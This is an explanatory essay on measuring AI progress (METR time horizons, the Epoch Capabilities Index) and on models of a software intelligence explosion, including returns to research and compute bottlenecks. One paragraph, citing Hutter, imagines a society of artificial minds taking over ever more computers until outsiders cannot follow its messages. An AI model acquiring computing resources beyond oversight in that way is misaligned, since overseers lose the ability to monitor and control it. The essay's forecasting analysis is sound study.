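In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks and a similar set of models. It was 131 days when measured from 2023, and 89 days when measured from 2024. The table gives METR's January estimates for five models. The last row uses a later estimate quoted by Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research group Forethought, in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026). The error range for that estimate comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

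| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |

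METR had first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, using the older tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report with a new set of harder tasks. It found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months. The two rates can differ because METR fits a line through many models, while this calculation uses only the first and last points, which come from different sets of tasks. A line that doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 27 hours after 20 months starts at about 34 minutes, which is within the error range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two rates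 would also agree if the one-hour and 27-hour models came out 17 months apart.

At the old seven-month doubling time, a one-hour horizon would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026, so growth has clearly been faster than the paper's long-run estimate. It is less clear that growth is still speeding up, because a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for the period since 2024.

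### How precise the estimates are

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. To measure a 12-hour horizon, researchers need to see a model fail at many longer tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. METR called the set "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

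In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave the original range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's writer had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The choice of curve adds another error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which make it flatter. According to Lewis, changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes *lowers* its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50 percent sooner.

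The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons because the estimates for different models share many errors. If METR's tasks happened to be easy for AI and this doubled every model's horizon, the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. However, a consistent error in the timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. One possible bias that remains untested is that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time as well.

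Gary Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus), he argues that the main problem with current AI is unreliability, which a chart of coin-flip success does not address. The difference between the two success rates is large and has lasted:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 (older tasks) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
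| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 h | About 4 h |

The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the 80 percent figure for Mythos comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an employer can hand over two days of work and expect it to be finished. But his objection barely affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80 percent success as at 50 percent, 213 days against 212. The fourfold gap between the two horizons is two doublings, so on these tasks 80 percent success arrives about 14 months after 50 percent success at the old pace, or seven months at the new one, though nobody can yet say how long 99 percent takes.

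### Unrealistic tasks and slow testers

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the broader argument that the tasks are too artificial, and the human testers too few and too unrepresentative, for us to learn much from the chart. Because a computer has to score the tasks, they leave little room for judgment. They also involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes.

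Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences and tried to measure their effect. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and the average score was 3.2 out of 16. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Models nonetheless improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. This is a decent reply to Witkin for moderately messy work, but no task in the study scored above 8, and writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

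The choice of testers affects the absolute numbers even more. METR gave some real problems in its own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times. A "one-hour" horizon therefore means an hour for a skilled programmer who is new to the code, and someone who knows the project might need only a few minutes.

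Another critic complained that people were drawing sweeping conclusions from very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the estimates rested on just 14 samples in the range that mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. METR's January update partly addressed this complaint by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. The changes raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57 percent. They also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so the measured growth rate depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

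The trend also appears outside METR's own tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, although they suspected that the benchmark's time estimates made growth look too fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a simplified version of the method to other benchmarks. Lewis accepts that similar curves appear in many domains, though they come from less careful measurements.

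A later version of the original paper has a more cautious title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Readers had often treated the chart as a countdown to AGI. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published by Second Thoughts in May 2025, argued that the study provided little information about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

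METR's November report went further towards answering its critics by including open-ended work. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but did worse when the work required judgment. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model with automatic rewards when a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder for a computer to check the choice of a research question.

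Records of real work also give lower numbers than the chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents at the company completed 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins 41 of them. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

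**score = σ(α(C − D))**

- C is the capability of the model, which becomes its index number.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is the benchmark's slope. A high α means that a small difference in capability produces a big difference in score.
- σ is the logistic function that METR also uses.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73 percent, and a model two units above scores 88 percent.

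The formula lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark. Model B scores 88 percent on the same benchmark and 50 percent on a hard one, while model C takes only the hard one and scores 73 percent. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, B is two units above A and C is one unit above B, so C is three units above A. Epoch doesn't know capability, difficulty or α in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores.

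*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities and that it uses one mainly for simplicity. Krakauer's finding that one common factor explains most of the differences between models makes this choice more defensible. But the units are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale and gave it 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one with 75.

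Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Naam's rule of thumb is that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. This agreement is partly to be expected, because the rule came from comparing METR's horizons with the index, but it does show that the index's straight line and the horizon's exponential curve can describe the same progress.

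### Has growth been steady?

Capability has not stopped growing for long on either measure, but it has grown unevenly. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and fourteen months later GPT-4o had one of about five minutes. That is half a doubling, where the seven-month trend predicts two. Over the next nine months, the horizon rose to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every two and a half months. The error ranges for GPT-4 and GPT-4o overlap, so the slow period may be partly noise. The ranges for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far apart, so the fast period almost certainly reflects a real change in what models could do on these tasks.

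Growth in Epoch's index also sped up in 2024. The obvious explanation is reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The exact date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI notes in its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the method is designed to find one sudden break, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

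Lewis suspects that the way the measures are built exaggerates the acceleration. METR combined a set of tasks that take seconds with a set that take minutes or hours. Errors compound over a long task, so raising a model's success rate at each step from 98 to 99 percent increases its chance of completing 50 steps from 36 to 61 percent. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

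Something similar may have happened to Epoch's index. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as companies released models designed for those subjects. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallower slope, showed no acceleration. If Lewis is right, the two measures share a flaw, so their agreement about 2024 is not independent confirmation.

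He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and METR's own figures give some reason for doubt. The two sets of tasks join at around a minute, and GPT-4 was already beyond that in March 2023, so the join doesn't easily explain why the horizon barely changed over the next year and then rose sharply.

A third measure, perplexity, tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Yet the horizon had already grown about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

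The likely reason is that these figures cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

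In spring 2026, measures of AI capability gave conflicting results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 16-hour horizon caused alarm online, but Marcus pointed out that it was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. METR had very few tasks long enough to test such a model, which favours Marcus's less alarming interpretation. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Unreleased models fit that pattern less well, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used them in estimating that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

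### No scale with equal steps

Suppose three students score 40, 60 and 80 on an exam. The marks rank the students, but the equal 20-mark gaps don't necessarily reflect equal differences in ability. If the last questions are much harder than the others, the difference between the second and third students may be far larger. On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal distances always mean equal amounts.

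Lewis argues that AI capability has no scale for measuring how much better one model is than another. Existing measures can usually show which of two models is better, but describing growth as "exponential", "slowing" or "accelerating" requires comparing the sizes of the gaps between models, and those sizes depend on the scale used.

Epoch's index uses a logistic function, which treats a rise in a benchmark score from 27 to 50 percent as equal to a rise from 73 to 88 percent. Nothing in the scores proves that these improvements are equally large. In the paper behind the index, a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis thinks the choice of curve affects the details more than the overall shape. He is more worried that benchmark designers adapt to the models. If progress slowed but each new benchmark separated the leading models more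 finely, the index could keep rising at the same rate.

METR's horizon is measured in a real unit, minutes of human work. Lewis found that each 6-percentage-point gain on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the share of tasks solved appears as exponential growth in the horizon. He suggests that this is because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder. A mathematics student can answer in an hour a question that would take most adults weeks of study, but few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

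The next table uses METR's 2026 estimates to show how far along the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 each model was, measured in minutes in one column and in doublings in the other.

| Model | 50% horizon | Share of the way, in minutes | Share of the way, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 5 min | 1% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 27% | 69% |
| o3 | 121 min | 56% | 86% |
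| GPT-5 | 214 min | 100% | 100% |

Nearly three-quarters of the progress in minutes came in the last six months, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more than two-thirds of the doublings had happened by the time that model came out. According to Lewis, the halfway model on Epoch's index was o1, from late 2024. That fits the count in doublings, which puts the halfway point between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not the count in minutes, which puts it near o3.

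The contrast is greater over a longer period. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the original version of Epoch's index, it was about twice as large, and many users felt it was smaller.

Taking the minutes literally leads to odd conclusions. In the estimates Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Opus 4.6, a minor update released less than three months later, would therefore count as a bigger advance (426 minutes) than the entire history of AI before it (293 minutes).

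This is a convincing argument against treating either chart as a graph of intelligence. A suitable choice of scale can turn any record that only rises into a straight line, for example by using the date on which a model first reached each level. But the argument is weaker when people care about the unit itself. A manager deciding which jobs to give an AI agent wants to know how long those jobs take people, and the horizon on such jobs has grown many times over, whatever that implies about intelligence. Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI progress, because a doubling of unemployment would matter in a way that a score of 300 on an index might not.

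The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks like a singularity. A shrinking doubling time is the sign of hyperbolic growth, and METR's doubling time has shrunk from seven months to 3.6. On Epoch's index, progress over the same years looks like a straight line with one bend in 2024. Ord's test measures how long one AI system takes to produce its successor. It avoids this difficulty because it uses calendar time, but someone still has to decide how much better a new system must be to count as a successor.

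## How could AI progress run away, and what could hold it back?

People did most of the research behind the growth described in the previous section. If AI systems take over that research, every improvement in AI also improves the researchers, so progress could keep accelerating. It could also slow down, because good ideas get harder to find and AI systems, like human researchers, need computers for their experiments.

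### The argument in three premises

I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers broke the claim into steps that critics can attack one at a time:

1. People will build AI that is as intelligent as they are.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

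Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so his argument could be sound even if the months-long explosion that people now debate never happens. He also said it holds only if nothing prevents these steps, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose rejected the first premise, arguing that human thought involves abilities no computer program can reproduce. Chalmers replied that the brain is itself a machine, so engineers could in principle copy what it does. John Searle's objection that a computer would not really understand anything does not affect the argument, which depends only on machines doing the design work well.

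The second premise requires a method of building AI that engineers can push further, for example with more compute or better training. (Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't push the method further to produce greater intelligence.) Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, however, predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks but not intelligent enough to transform a field such as software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defends the premise by arguing that people are probably just the first life form on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent one possible.

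Most of today's disagreement is about the third premise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if machines did all the research, each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the research might run short of something else it needs. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale of intelligence, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

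People might also intervene. Eth and Davidson compare this to the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and dropped them as cases fell. Public pressure could hold back AI when progress seemed too fast and let it speed up when progress seemed too slow, which would keep growth roughly steady.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter imagines a society of artificial minds running on computers that keep getting faster. People outside would see it take over more and more computers, or do more and more on the same ones, until its messages came too fast and were too compressed to tell apart from noise. They might never be able to confirm that intelligence had exploded. The minds inside would speed up along with their surroundings, so their own lives would feel normal and the outside world would seem to slow down.

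### The race between researchers and ideas

Eth and Davidson explain the third premise with a toy model. A fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers, and later four.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if ideas get much harder | Time | Papers needed if ideas get slightly harder | Time |
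|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Suppose the workforce doubles with each doubling in progress. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, it also takes longer, and progress keeps slowing. If it needs only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If that pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

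Economists write the same race as an equation:

**dA/dt = E × A^(1−β)**

- A is software efficiency, or how much AI work one unit of compute can do.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- E is research effort, here the number of researchers at work.
- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E/A^β. It rises in proportion to research effort and falls as software improves, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

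While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, E grows in proportion to A, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers if the software is twice as efficient. The growth rate is then proportional to A/A^β, or A^(1−β). As software improves, this rate rises if β is below 1, falls if β is above 1, and stays constant if β is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential.

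Researchers usually state this condition in terms of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the equation above, A^β grows in proportion to that total. Doubling the total therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β), so r equals 1/β. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1.

The value of r also determines how fast this happens. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers share the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. That is 0.89 times as long when r is 1.2, and 1.35 times as long when r is 0.7. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

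| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 27 days | 30 days | 41 days |
| 3rd | 24 days | 30 days | 55 days |
| 4th | 22 days | 30 days | 74 days |
| 5th | 19 days | 30 days | 100 days |
| Time for ten doublings | 6 months | 10 months | 4.5 years |

At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine months. The process would stop earlier, because r has to fall to zero at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of computers can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

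Progress can be fast even as it slows down. At r = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare very roughly to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware together. These gains would also come when AI could already do the work of its own developers.

### How big the first jump might be

The table assumes that software efficiency doubles in a month once AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson estimate that the doubling time in 2025 was about six months, and guess that full automation would cut it to a month or two. This first jump comes from suddenly having far more researchers and doesn't depend on r.

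Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI alone has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

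This calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. The first such system might instead need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson point out that ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The jump would come later, as the cost of running the system fell.

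### Estimates of r

AI does not yet do all AI research, so economists estimate r from the history of human research. The quick method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson try this for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 percent, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution with this figure.

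Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* why such caution is justified. They studied computer chess and four other kinds of software. For chess, the field with the best data, they found that dividing the growth rates probably overstates returns by a wide margin. Their own statistical estimate was 0.83, which is below the threshold.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
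|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (meeting a list of logical conditions) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.9, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 3.2.

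That is the best evidence for an explosion in the kind of AI that matters most here, but counting papers is a poor way to measure effort. Language models rely on a design feature called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the work behind it. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute since late 2022. This change alone lowered their estimate of r from well above the threshold to about 0.96, just below it.

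The estimates of r have known errors in both directions. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute, which would make the estimates too high. Chan and colleagues add that some software advances, including the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only in systems trained with a lot of compute. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and abilities that earlier models lacked. Eth and Davidson think each of these omissions could double r. Their best guess is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if compute stops growing. These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and the final range doesn't settle whether progress would run away.

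Davidson and Tom Houlden turned such guesses into probabilities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a second Forethought paper. They combined ranges for r, the size of the first jump and the distance to the physical limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from hardware.

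Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. They start from today's doubling time of 4.5 months and assume no initial jump. Each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. After 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

One number in Chan and colleagues' calculation is doubtful. In the fuller version of the equation, research effort enters as E^λ, and r is λ/β. They set λ to 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would still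 be fast, but it would take about 23 months instead of 17, so the pace depends on λ as well as r.

### More copies or better minds

Most versions of the model describe AI researchers becoming more numerous, not smarter. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would probably change very little.

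Including intelligence in the model could raise or lower the estimate. One brilliant researcher may find what a thousand mediocre ones would miss, which would make the feedback stronger than the model implies. But if intelligence has grown more slowly than efficiency, which Ho and Whitfill think is plausible, the returns would be lower.

They also doubt that the equation holds at such speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

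### Researchers who wait for computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers, most of them might spend their days waiting for compute.

How much this would hold back progress depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Bicycle frames and wheels have a σ of zero, since extra frames are useless without extra wheels. When σ is above 1, a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. The next table shows how research output changes when the number of researchers rises and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

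| σ | Output with 1,000 times as many researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the middle row, where even an unlimited supply of extremely capable AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

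In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the loop weakens in proportion to compute's share of research spending. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

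They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 data points that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies reacted by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other.

On that reading, σ is 2.58 and compute would not prevent an explosion. But the largest models also became much larger, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring compute by how many experiments it could run at the size of the latest models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is not statistically different from zero.

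The two results use the same spending records, which show compute taking a growing share of the companies' money. Raw compute was getting cheaper, so buying so much more of it looks like a choice to replace people with machines. But the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, so spending more on experiments suggests that the companies couldn't do without them.

The data can't show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. The second analysis therefore treats the number of full-size experiments as constant, although that is one of the two inputs it is meant to compare. The assumed ratio is also uncertain. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments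 and 10 percent to final training runs, though the estimate may define experiments differently.

Ho and Whitfill take a middle position, with σ at 1 and compute making up about two-thirds of the cost of research. This cuts every estimate of r to a third, so an explosion would need an original estimate above 3. All of their central estimates are below that, and only the top of their range for language models reaches it.

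### Replies to the compute objection

One reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If they must keep up with the latest models, a given stock of computers can run only the same number of full-size experiments as before, because the same software improvements let companies train larger models.

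Eth and Davidson also argue that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind, however large, doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Nobody has shown that they could, although it seems a natural task for a very capable researcher who is short of compute.

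Abundant AI labour could also make better use of each experiment. Millions of careful AI researchers could check each one for mistakes before running it, stop it once the result was clear, and compare the findings with everything already known. They could also do work that needs little compute, such as improving the harness around a model. Even with a ceiling of 30 times today's speed, ten years of software progress would still take only four months if ideas got no harder to find.

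These replies make it doubtful that σ is close to zero, but an explosion requires more than that, because the ceiling disappears only when σ reaches 1. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of old data. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

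### Work that AI can't do

The model also assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of it and AI did the rest instantly, the work would go only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gives a company more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, and capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency alone soon stops helping much, because the human tasks limit the overall speed.

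Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the compute, cutting the first one's use to almost nothing nearly doubles overall efficiency, and then progress stalls until AI learns to improve the second. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

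Progress could accelerate even before AI research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate how much help from AI would be enough. Past data suggest that a 15 percent rise in research effort eventually makes software about 15 percent more efficient, and that this gain adds about one point to the index. So if each new point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, every point leads to another, and progress accelerates without extra people or compute.

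Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent. It comes from Anthropic engineers who said Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points on the index. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average since February 2025, and they also think the gain per point has been rising.

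### Software loops and hardware loops

The loop described so far involves only software, and it could run fast because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists. The main delay is training. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more.

A fixed delay rules out a mathematical singularity but not very fast growth. Suppose each new system takes three months to build, and its capability is the previous system's capability plus the square of that number. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year.

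Developers could also shorten the delay. Eth and Davidson suggest that if software improvements made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Other improvements, such as better tools or a short period of extra training, don't require building a new model. Ord doubts that developers could keep shortening the cycle indefinitely.

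In a second feedback loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this loop in 1985, with the same shrinking doubling times as Yudkowsky's later example of a speed explosion. According to Eth and Davidson, each doubling of total spending on hardware research halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these figures may be somewhat too high. The spending also covered equipment, which AI labour can't replace.

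This loop would be slow even if returns were high, because better chips have to be manufactured and installed in data centres before they are any use, and new factories and data centres take years to build. AI could help with design long before it could speed up construction, so the first effect might be a backlog of better designs waiting for production.

In a third loop, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening inside AI companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an "industrial explosion", in which a similar process spreads to the whole economy and industrial growth keeps speeding up.

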